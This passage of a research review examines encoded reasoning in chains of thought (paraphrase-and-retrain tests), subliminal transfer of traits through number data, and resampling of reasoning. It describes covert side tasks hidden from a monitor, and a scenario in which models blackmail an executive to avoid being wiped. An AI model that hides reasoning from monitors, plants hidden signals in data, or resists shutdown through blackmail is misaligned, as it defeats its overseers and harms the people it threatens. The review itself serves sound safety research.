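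The paraphrases made in chunks have other oddities. For example, in a problem about the corners of a rectangle, the paraphraser added "This doesn't help with X", although the problem has no X.

This did surprisingly little harm. In the formula D = (1 − r)C + h, D is the total damage, C is the value of the code, r is the share of cases in which the code survives, and h is the ordinary damage from the rewrite. Here h is probably above zero. If so, and D is still small, then the value lost by removing a code, (1 − r)C, must be even smaller.

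In the rectangle problem, however, the paraphraser kept the calculations in the same order and copied their numbers and symbols, although it put each multi-line calculation on one line. The rewrite would probably have disrupted a code in the connecting words or line breaks, but a code in the order of the steps, or in the choice of which intermediate expressions to write out, could have survived.

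### How large a code could have escaped

In discussion with readers, Roger estimated an upper limit. From looking at the paraphrases, he would have been very surprised if they had broken less than a fifth of the link between formatting and content. In the notation above, r is then at most 0.8. If the rewrite did no damage of its own,

$$C \le \frac{D}{1-0.8} = 5D$$

Roger put this limit at about 7 percentage points, which implies an observed gap of about 1.4 points. He did not find this very frightening, given that reasoning added 50 points or more. A gap of 5 points in a future model would worry him a great deal. By the same formula, a code could then account for up to 25 points, about half of the benefit of reasoning.

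The calculation is useful but uncertain. The one-fifth figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, and multiplying the gap by five also multiplies its uncertainty. Roger put the standard error of each score at about 1 point. If the two scores are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the upper end of its 95% interval is about 4.2 points, or 21 after multiplying by five. The interval is probably somewhat narrower because both copies answered the same questions. Chance differences between training runs, which Roger's standard error formula leaves out, would widen it.

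He also noted that accuracy is an imperfect measure of how much reasoning a code carries. A small amount of visible reasoning might account for most of the 50 points, and the rest of the thinking might add little to the score wherever it takes place.

The test would fail if the paraphraser consistently swapped one format for another. If it turned every numbered list into a bulleted one and vice versa, the code would survive with its symbols exchanged, and the second copy could still learn it. Always using bullets would break the code, as would choosing between the two formats at random. Roger tried to combine these approaches by giving the paraphraser rules for standard formatting and sampling its output with some randomness.

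One commenter thought a paraphraser was more likely to substitute words consistently when it rewrote a whole trace than when it worked in chunks. If so, the slightly lower scores with chunks are weak evidence of a hidden code, because rewriting in chunks would have disrupted it more. The unevenness of the chunked text is a simpler explanation. Roger thought the difference was probably real, since it appeared with several base models, but the experiment doesn't show whether a disrupted code or uneven text caused it.

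Another commenter worried that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have learned the same code as its successor and preserved it when paraphrasing. Roger thought this very unlikely, though he agreed that other paraphrasers were worth trying. He had tried a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but had great difficulty getting it to paraphrase long texts.

The test also assumes that the first copy learns the code from the original traces. If 10,000 examples are too few for that, both copies work without the code and score alike, even if the model that wrote the traces used it heavily. If the first copy scored far below that model, it would have failed to learn something, though not necessarily a code.

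Roger raised the related possibility that a code might help a model discover good ways of solving problems during reinforcement learning. The second copy could then learn those methods from the plain-language paraphrases, and would do better than a model that had never had the code. He still thought high accuracy would be surprising, because the code would have to be valuable during learning but unnecessary afterwards.

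### Codes carried by meaning

A model checking a formula can test it equally well with 3 or 4, so its choice can store one bit. A good paraphrase keeps the number because it is part of the meaning. Roger said he was more worried about this kind of code, which paraphrasing would not remove. He guessed that the models of the time used it as little as they used codes in formatting, but his experiment supports only the claim that they made little use of codes in formatting.

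A reader described a more human form of hidden reasoning, in which a model may lean strongly towards an answer for reasons it has learned not to state, then build a respectable case for it. It might go along with an objectionable request and write only about its wish to be helpful. People often do this, and the text that language models learn from contains many examples. Paraphrasing the reasoning would leave that case intact, and the model would reach the same answer.

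"Code" seems like the wrong word for this, since no later step has to decode anything. But it prevents a person from learning why the model acted by reading its reasoning, and the paraphrase-and-retrain test was not designed to detect it.

### Two later models

In 2026 Anthropic applied Roger's procedure to two much stronger models. The *System Card* (2026) released with Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test with 11,000 mathematical traces. Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased them, using a new prompt that made it copy long passages less often than Roger's paraphraser had. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the same paraphraser and 9,000 traces.

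| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 10,000 | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| Paraphraser | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Test problems | MATH | AIME 2025 | Internal maths benchmark |
| Originals against paraphrases | Very close | Very similar | Very similar |

Both later tests used traces from before the end of training, because repeating the work on the final model would have been expensive. Anthropic argues that encoded reasoning would emerge gradually if it emerged at all, and that most of the reinforcement learning was already done. That is plausible, but a code that emerged gradually could also have been too weak to detect at the checkpoint and stronger by release.

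AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Anthropic drew 16 answers to each problem from each copy, or 480 per copy. If both copies solved every problem about 80% of the time (a made-up figure), the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. The test would then detect a true gap of 5 points, the size that would have alarmed Roger, only about half the time. With 1,500 independent answers per copy at the same accuracy, it would detect that gap about 93% of the time. If the copies nearly always solve some problems and almost never solve others, the answers vary less, and the 480-answer test would detect the gap more often than estimated here.

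Anthropic draws two conclusions from the similar scores. The first is that information lost in Sonnet 4's paraphrasing made no meaningful contribution to the model's performance, which follows fairly directly, within the error bars. The second is that most of the information the model uses from its reasoning on maths tasks is probably understandable to humans. This also assumes that whatever survives a paraphrase is readable, but a code in the order of the steps would survive without being readable.

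The traces give some support to the second conclusion. Anthropic reports that both models' reasoning was consistently readable and in the same ordinary language as their answers. A reader would at least notice if a model had switched entirely to private notation.

Anthropic warns that Mythos Preview's reasoning may not always include what a monitor would need to know, even though it probably contains no encoded content. In SHADE-Arena, a test where a model has to carry out a harmful side task alongside an ordinary one without alerting a monitor, Mythos Preview's reasoning tended to stay on the ordinary task and not mention the other. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in 26% of cases, down from 74% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. Nothing suggests that these models hid a plan in their punctuation. They may have needed little or no written reasoning for the side task,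 or have written about it in a way that didn't reveal it.

### How likely a code was to begin with

A null result is stronger evidence when the test is more powerful, but the conclusion also depends on how likely a code seemed before the test. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the test detects a code in 40% of models that have one and gives a false alarm in 5% of models that don't.

| Chance of a code before the test | After a null result | After a positive result |
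|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3% | 14% |
| 20% | 14% | 67% |
| 50% | 39% | 89% |

After a null result, someone who gave a hidden code a 50% chance before the test should still take the possibility seriously, while someone who gave it 2% can dismiss it but could nearly have done so without the test. With a starting estimate that low, even a positive result is more likely to be a false alarm than a real detection.

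There are good reasons to start with a low estimate of how likely a model is to hide reasoning in its outputs. Guo and colleagues reported at ICLR in 2026 that models often lose accuracy when they have to reason in ciphers. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* found that models learning from worked examples to hide reasoning in the formatting of unrelated text needed 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as they needed to learn to hide a message, and some never learned to hide reasoning. A code this hard to learn is less likely to arise by accident.

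But the same difficulty weakens the retraining test. The first copy has to learn the code by imitating a fairly small number of examples in which nobody has pointed it out. If a code arose over a long course of reinforcement learning, a short round of imitation might well fail to pass it on.

Roger thinks the chance that a model develops a code depends on how much reinforcement learning it has had and how strongly the training rewards a code. Companies do a lot of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a code might help because English is wordy. This is partly why he chose maths. He thinks his results mostly rule out some people's expectation that even a mild limit on length would produce a lot of hidden reasoning. But all of his traces came from a checkpoint with a fairly generous allowance for thinking, so they provide little evidence about models with a tight one.

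Training against a monitor could give a model a stronger incentive to disguise its reasoning, because the model is penalised for what it writes but may still need to work something out to earn its reward. Roger agreed with a commenter that models trained this way would have been more interesting to study. The three null results on maths leave this case largely untested, since maths problems give a model no particular reason to conceal anything.

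Anthropic tries to keep the reward from depending on the content of the reasoning, but has sometimes failed. It discloses that a technical error during Opus 4.6's training exposed the reasoning to the reward in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, all of them requests for long reports on topics related to misuse. That seems too few to teach the model an elaborate code. Anthropic also acknowledges that it inadvertently influenced Mythos Preview's reasoning during training.

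Opus 4.6 also began by imitating reasoning from earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5. This probably helps keep its traces in ordinary language, but it could also pass habits from one generation to the next. The paraphraser was another Claude model, so it might share some of those habits. Using a paraphraser from a different company would remove doubt about whether it does.

More recent models give somewhat more reason for concern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Jargon makes an odd convention harder to notice, though it is not itself a code. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranked Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company had tested at controlling what appears in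 its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Codes had seemed unlikely in earlier models partly because those models had poor control over their own reasoning.

A fourth null result of the same kind would not add much, because the three tests used closely related paraphrasers on the same kind of problem. A code that survived one would probably have survived the others. A more informative test would plant a known code in the traces, then measure how much of it the paraphraser removes and whether a copy trained on the unparaphrased traces learns it.

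## Hidden signals in training data that looks meaningless, 2025 to 2026

Roger's retraining test measured how well a new copy of a model learned to solve maths problems from another model's text. Training on such text can also pass on traits unrelated to the task. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model trained only on lists of numbers can come to favour the same animal as the model that wrote them. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026.

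The model that writes the data is the teacher, and the model trained on it is the student. Because the data affects the student through training, a tester who changes the numbers can see the effect only after training a new student on the changed lists and questioning it.

### How a trait passes through numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, follow the original design closely:

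1. Give the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, telling it that it loves a certain animal.
2. Ask the teacher to continue thousands of short lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Throw out every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Take a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction about the animal, and train it on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
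5. Ask this student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

In the original study, student models trained on the output of a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before training. Teachers also passed on preferences through code and mathematical reasoning. Teachers trained to misbehave in a broad range of situations passed on this behavior through numbers, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations.

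The strength of the effect varies widely. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) had teacher models that loved wolves write solutions to school maths problems, then removed wrong answers and any mention of wolves. After Gemma 3, a small open model, was trained on these solutions, the probability that it would name the wolf as its favourite animal rose from 3% to 57%. With solutions from a neutral teacher, it stayed at 3%. For most other animals and models, the rise was a few percentage points or less. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tested eight further kinds of task and found some transfer of animal preferences in all of them.

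Cloud and colleagues also tried to detect the trait without training a student. Language models that judged the number lists could not identify it, and putting the lists in a model's prompt as examples did not reveal it either. The student had to train on the lists, and apparently had to start from the same random weights as the model that generated them, since Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different weights.

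### Why reading the lists reveals nothing

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure the signal in a list r, written in reply to a request p, by how much more probable the list is under the owl instruction than under a neutral one:

$$G(p,r) = \log P(r \mid \text{owl}, p) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral}, p)$$

The second term is an average over several neutral instructions. G can be positive or negative for a single list. Its average over the lists that the owl-loving teacher writes equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how different they are. That average is never negative, and is above zero whenever the instruction changes the teacher's choice of numbers at all.

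Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each list is 1% more probable under the owl instruction than under the neutral one. One list would be almost no evidence of which instruction was used. But 10,000 such lists would together be about 10⁴³ times as probable under the owl instruction (1.01 multiplied by itself 10,000 times). A judge who only looks for owl-like numbers would miss this evidence, though it would be overwhelming to someone who has the teacher and can guess the instruction, because she can compute both probabilities.

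### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for why a student from the same starting point should be affected. A simplified version goes as follows. Teacher and student begin with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The teacher learns the trait through a small change Δ in its weights. This also changes its output on the number task, by approximately JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student now takes one small step towards matching the teacher's output. With a squared-error loss and learning rate η, its weights change by

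$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta$$

and the overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

$$\Delta \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

Because a squared length can't be negative, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction unless the trait had no effect on the numbers. If Δ was a training step that strengthened the trait, the student's step strengthens it too.

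A student with different starting weights has its own version of J, called K, and its own change that would strengthen the trait, called d. The overlap becomes η(Kd)·(JΔ). This is the dot product of two different vectors, so it can be positive, negative or close to zero.

A made-up model with only two weights, a and b, shows the difference. Its answer on the number task is a + 0.2b, and b alone sets its preference for owls. Raising b by 1 in the teacher raises the teacher's answer by 0.2. Training a student with the same formula to match that answer raises both a and b, so its preference for owls increases slightly. If the student's formula is a − 0.2b instead, training raises a and lowers b, so its preference for owls decreases. More varied data strengthens the effect in the first student. If some tasks have the answer a + 0.2b and others a + 0.5b, the student can match the teacher on both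 only by raising b by the full 1.

The argument also explains why the prompt test found nothing, since reading a list doesn't change any weights. But it covers only one small step towards the teacher's full output, whereas actual students take many steps and usually train only on numbers sampled from that output. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tracked the overlap throughout training in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The student was trained only to match extra teacher outputs that stood for no digit, yet it recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Its steps pointed in a helpful direction 78% of the time, but the overlap was tiny, with a mean cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

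Liu and colleagues found a similar build-up in language models. The signal G in a single list correlated only weakly, at 0.05 to 0.27, with the effect of one training step on that list. When they sorted the lists into ten groups by G and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average G and how far its student moved was around 0.8. The difference is partly arithmetic, because group averages nearly always correlate better than single items do, but training also adds up many small effects.

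Another gap in the argument is that instructing the teacher to love owls leaves its weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The researchers found that such an instruction acts much like adding one fixed vector to the model's internal state, and that the students learned a closely aligned vector. Removing the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. The vector makes the model talk about owls when the topic is animals, and it also slightly changes which digits the model chooses, in ways that carry no meaning. A student that learns the vector from those digits therefore also learns the preference for owls.

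### Students from other base models

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tests whether the link between animals and numbers is meaningful. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful associations, but transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. The link therefore seems to be largely accidental and to differ from model to model.

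Tang and colleagues nevertheless found some transfer between different models. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models that come in several versions with different starting weights or training data. For each pairing, they trained many students with varied settings. Control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the animal preference. Tang and colleagues counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. Chance alone would rarely have put more than 6% of students above all the controls.

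| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in another order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, other starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, other starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
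| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not strictly necessary, but without one the effect is usually so small that an ordinary experiment with a few students would miss it. In Pythia, the strongest cross-model results often came from long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may be weak evidence about normal use. In rare cases, a student did change a lot, by up to 61 points in the third row.

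The choice of student matters even among versions of the same model. Tang and colleagues paired publicly released checkpoints, saved at many points in Pythia's original training, as teachers and students. An early checkpoint passed its preference on to later checkpoints more strongly than to a copy of itself. A tester who had trained only the matching copy would have seen a weak effect and underestimated how strongly the data could transmit the preference.

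Scores can also carry a hidden signal. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trains on its own outputs and receives only a score for each one from another model, the judge. Traits still passed from some judges to some students, and removing only the difference in scores between the judges stopped the transfer. Judges with the same preference but built on another model favoured different pieces of text, and no transfer was detected.

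### Shuffling, redrawing and masking the numbers

Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all of a teacher's answers before training GPT-4.1 nano on them. This kept every number but destroyed their order and any link between a number and the request it answered. Transfer of the teacher's trait fell sharply. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues reported the same result for Qwen and Gemma in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025). Both groups concluded that the signal was in the sequences, not in how often the teacher used particular numbers.

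Tang and colleagues' results with randomly redrawn lists seem to contradict this. They redrew the lists using only the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers, and in Pythia these lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer. For example, Pythia's probability of naming the dog was 73% after training on a dog-loving teacher's real lists, 46% after training on the redrawn lists and 1% in the control. In OLMo, the redrawn lists kept only 5% to 36% of the transfer.

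To test whether the particular numbers mattered, Tang and colleagues kept the same set of frequencies but assigned them to other numbers of the same digit length. In five of six comparisons, transfer fell almost to the control level.

The length of the lists probably explains part of the disagreement. The Pythia teachers behind the 40% to 92% figures wrote only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers per answer, so there was almost no order to destroy. The redrawn lists had about ten numbers, so the student saw far more draws from the teacher's frequencies than in the real data. With a single redrawn number per answer, the share kept for the dog fell from 62% to 29%. Among teachers that wrote longer lists, even ten redrawn numbers kept only 11%, which is close to the earlier shuffling results. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the strong OLMo teachers also wrote mostly one number.

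Schrodi and colleagues then looked for the tokens that carry the signal. At each position in a list, they compared what teachers with different favourite animals would have written next. The teachers mostly agree, but where they differ, for example where an owl-loving teacher would write 517 and a cat-loving one 512, the researchers call the token a divergence token. When they masked these tokens so that the student no longer trained to predict them, most of the transfer disappeared. Nief and colleagues describe the effect as eliminated.

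| Change to the training data | Models | Transfer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle numbers across all answers | GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen, Gemma | Most |
| Redraw numbers at the teacher's frequencies | Pythia | 8% to 60% |
| Redraw numbers at the teacher's frequencies | OLMo | 64% to 95% |
| Mask divergence tokens | Qwen, Gemma | Most or all |

Masking is the most precise of these changes because it leaves the rest of the data alone, but it also requires the most knowledge. The tester needs the teacher, the instruction that gave it the trait, and other teachers for comparison. An auditor who has only a file of numbers from an unknown source could shuffle them and retrain, but could not tell which tokens to mask.

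### What paraphrasing does to the signal

Schrodi and colleagues also found that rewording the requests in the training data weakened transfer, and Hadley and Gultepe list paraphrasing among the small changes that destroy the signal. But when Yanagisawa and colleagues reworded the instructions around maths problems, using more than 5,000 versions written by GPT-5, many of their students still acquired the trait. Tests for hidden dependencies usually paraphrase the model's output. The Schrodi and Yanagisawa groups reworded the requests and left the teacher's output as it was, so their results give little evidence about how well such tests work.

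In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, the training data consisted of paraphrases. A teacher model that preferred dolphins reworded sentences about microscopes or software updates, and a judge model discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Students trained on the remaining paraphrases preferred dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral paraphraser. The rise was 11 points for eagles and 2 to 3 for wolves and elephants, with no clear effect for owls. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the teacher's paraphrases still raised the preference for dolphins by 18 points. The margins of error cover variation between questions but not between training runs, though a rise this large in two separate datasets is unlikely to be due to chance.

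The teacher did the paraphrasing in this experiment, so the result shows that rewording can add a hidden signal. It doesn't show whether an unbiased paraphraser would remove one. This is another reason for retraining tests like Roger's to use a paraphraser from a different model family than the student, since the student is then less likely to pick up any signal the paraphraser adds.

Draganov and colleagues report in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that traits deliberately planted in ordinary text can survive defences that filter or reword the data. Faint associations with the trait are more likely in ordinary text than in numbers, so the surviving signal may lie partly in the text's meaning. That would also help explain why preferences pass between model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers.

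### False nulls from the wrong student

Training details that seem irrelevant can cause a negative result. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the model's own weights and trains a small add-on whose size is called its rank. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for eagles transferred weakly to Qwen2.5 at rank 8, the setting in the original study, and strongly at rank 64. The transfer weakened again at very high ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

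The system prompt made an even larger difference. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student named the wolf in 98% of its answers about animals under that prompt, but in 1% under Qwen's usual system prompt. A tester who used the usual prompt would have concluded that the data was harmless.

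Later results make Nief and colleagues' conclusion that the effect is a fragile artefact of LoRA look too strong. They also show that several published null results applied only to the particular setup tested. Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all of Pythia's weights, provided they used plain gradient descent instead of the more common AdamW method. They found that plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had reported doesn't work, works even with LoRA at a learning rate several hundred times higher than AdamW needs. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Llama 3, which had looked nearly immune, acquires preferences once the experimenters add random tokens or emojis to the system prompt, or train only the table that turns tokens into numbers.

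A test can also miss a hidden signal if it asks the student only about the teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours and measured the students' liking for all 30. Some students picked up a preference for a related colour more strongly than for the teacher's favourite. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that a preference sometimes rose sharply during training and then fell, so a single measurement at the end would miss it.

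False alarms are just as easy to produce, because training on numbers can shift a model's preferences even when the numbers carry no hidden signal. Yanagisawa and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on random numbers, and the probability that it would name the panda rose from 0.9% to 4.1%. Numbers from a teacher that preferred pandas raised it only to 1.9%. Students trained on a neutral teacher's data are therefore a fairer comparison than the untrained model alone, and in this case their probability was 0.8%.

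That comparison needs several datasets to be reliable. Nief and colleagues asked each student 5,000 questions, but found that the result depended much more on which random batch of lists the teacher had written than on chance in the student's training. Because all 5,000 answers come from one student trained on one batch, a tester can learn a lot from them about that student but much less about the teacher. Nief and colleagues generated six batches for most of their experiments.

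## Editing reasoning compared with resampling it, 2025 to 2026

Training a new student for every change to the data is slow, and the student is not the model that wrote the data. In a chain of thought, a tester can change one sentence and let the original model continue from there. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by having another model insert mistakes, and others have since written replacement sentences by hand.

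If editing a model's reasoning doesn't change its answer, the model may have ignored the new text or written the removed idea again later. The answer may also change by chance, since a reasoning model that continues twice from the same point can reach two different answers.

### How well models recover from an edit

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 maths problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which all nine models had solved. They stopped each chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, altered it, and had the same model continue eight times.

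Six of the seven conditions altered only the latest step, by inserting random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, the opening of an unrelated chain of thought, a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a step written by another model. The seventh paraphrased everything up to that point.

The models mostly recovered. In most conditions, they still answered nearly every problem correctly in at least five of the eight continuations. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and larger models recovered better.

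However, irrelevant or misleading text sometimes made the reasoning more than three times as long, because the models had to recover from it. A tester who recorded only the answers would have missed this and seen almost no dependence on the altered step.

Paraphrasing made the reasoning shorter and less accurate. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", which seem to prompt a model to look for its own errors. In one published example, the paraphraser turned a hesitant opening into a confident textbook solution.

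The paraphraser left out expressions of doubt, which are part of the text's meaning, so the drop in accuracy need not mean that paraphrasing disrupted a hidden code. Von Recum and colleagues compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to confirm that the meaning was the same, but a check of the mathematics could easily miss this omission. The comparison between conditions is also uneven, because a paraphrase could change 90% of the chain while the other edits changed one step.

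### Resampling importance and counterfactual importance

*Thought Anchors* uses 100 continuations instead of one edited trace. The experiment used a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained to reason like DeepSeek's R1. It covered ten MATH problems that the model solved in 25% to 75% of attempts, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

To measure the importance of sentence Sᵢ, the tester collects two sets of final answers. For the first set, A, the model continues from just after Sᵢ. For the second, A′, it continues from just before Sᵢ and so writes a new sentence Tᵢ in its place. The resampling importance of Sᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers:

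$$D_{KL}\big[\,p(A')\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

This measure works poorly for overdetermined sentences. If the model has just written that it will multiply 6 by 4, for example, nearly every new sentence will say that the result is 24. Counterfactual importance therefore uses only the continuations in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the old one:

$$D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

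A separate model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below 0.8. This threshold is the median similarity across all pairs of original and replacement sentences, so about half of the replacements count as different.

A made-up example shows how much the filter can matter. Suppose the model answers correctly 80% of the time after the original sentence and 40% of the time after a sentence with a different meaning, but that 90% of the replacements mean the same as the original. Without the filter, accuracy is

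0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%

which gives a resampling importance of only 0.005. With the filter, the counterfactual importance is 0.38.

The filter makes the estimate noisier, though. In this example, only ten of the 100 replacements would count, and *Thought Anchors* warns that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten. With five usable replacements and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 22 percentage points. The estimates are least reliable for calculations and restatements of the problem, because these were overdetermined more often than plans or expressions of doubt.

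Counterfactual importance also picks out different sentences than the older method of cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer. Calculations had the largest effect with forced answers, while plans and expressions of doubt had the largest effect with resampling.

One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four binary digits for each 6, which gives 20, but the leading 6 needs only three. Sentence 13 of its reasoning introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal, which eventually led to the right answer, 19. The chance of a correct answer jumped at that sentence when the model could continue reasoning, but not when it had to answer immediately, because it had not yet done the conversion.

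Resampling takes a lot of compute. Generating 100 continuations from each sentence of a 144-sentence trace produces 14,400 continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long. Macar and colleagues name the compute required as their method's main limitation and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring.

### When a removed idea comes back

Macar and colleagues applied the method to a decision by a model that manages email at a fictional company. The model learns from the emails that the new technology chief will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose the affair.

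The researchers tested two Qwen models, DeepSeek's R1 and a large version of Llama. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. They used a judge model to sort the final responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. They used another prompt to sort the sentences by function, such as assessing the situation, finding leverage, making a plan or expressing a wish to survive.

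Because removed ideas often resurface, they measured resilience, the number of rounds an idea survives in the following procedure:

1. Remove the sentence and have the model continue from that point.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to the removed one.
3. If it is similar enough, remove it too and repeat. Otherwise stop.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about one to four rounds.

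A stricter measure of importance, which they call counterfactual++, uses only continuations in which the idea never returns:

$$D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

The measured effect of self-preservation sentences was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no decision near 50%, that corresponds to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Two samples of 100 answers from the same evenly split decision would differ by about 0.01 on this measure on average by chance, so the result is compatible with no effect.

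With repeated removal, plans had much more effect than other types of sentence. On the ordinary counterfactual measure, all types had looked about equally important.

However, the definition may account for part of the high score for plans. A model that ends up blackmailing someone will nearly always write a sentence about it. A tester who keeps only the continuations without such a sentence therefore removes most of the blackmail, whether or not the original plan caused it. The finding on self-preservation is less open to this objection, because a model can write a blackmail email without first saying that it wants to survive.

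That finding shows that a sentence that looks like a motive can make little or no difference to the decision, so a monitor that searches for such sentences could give them too much weight. It does not show that the models lacked a drive to survive, because the emails about the wipe were still in the prompt and a goal can influence a model without appearing in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues make a similar point and call the result suggestive.

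### Handwritten, borrowed and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that might deter a model from blackmail or from whistleblowing (here, reporting the affair to others). Each was an expression of doubt, a mention of ethical concerns or consequences, a suggested alternative, a question or a call to pause.

The researchers wrote some of the off-policy sentences themselves and took others from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different context. For the on-policy version, they had the model write many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

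The off-policy sentences barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. The resampled sentences changed them much more, and those with certain meanings eliminated the behaviour. The results were similar whether the researchers inserted the sentences at the most influential positions or at random ones.

They also looked at the 128 characters before and after each insertion to see the model's immediate reaction. The table includes results from a similar experiment on maths problems. In the cases the table leaves out, the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept to its plan.

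| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: new plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: new plan | Maths: no effect | Maths: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
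| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences prompted an immediate change of plan almost as often as resampled ones did but, unlike resampled ones, hardly changed the blackmail rate. The models presumably responded to the handwritten sentence briefly and then returned to their earlier plan. A tester could have overestimated the effect by reading only the next few words, or wrongly concluded from the decision alone that the model had ignored the sentence.

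In maths, handwritten sentences were the most likely to have an effect, and resampled ones were the least likely. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a comment on strategy does. Text the model would not have written can therefore be a reasonable probe for some tasks and a poor one for others.

The resampled sentences may also have differed in content from the handwritten ones. One of them, "However, that's speculative", is an objection to the specific idea the model had just generated, whereas a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could be inserted anywhere. Some of the advantage may come from this better fit rather than from the model having written the sentence.

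Resampling is not always the stronger intervention. In *steering models by editing their chain of thought*, resampling barely changed behaviour and produced "different phrasings of the same behavior", while inserting text worked better. Macar and colleagues kept only resampled sentences with a meaning they had chosen in advance, which makes a large effect more likely. Without that selection, a model already following a course of action will mostly write sentences that continue it.

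### Moving reasoning away from the hint that shaped it

Hidden information can also influence a whole chain of thought without appearing in any one sentence. Macar and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions and a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They used the same 14-billion-parameter model as *Thought Anchors*.

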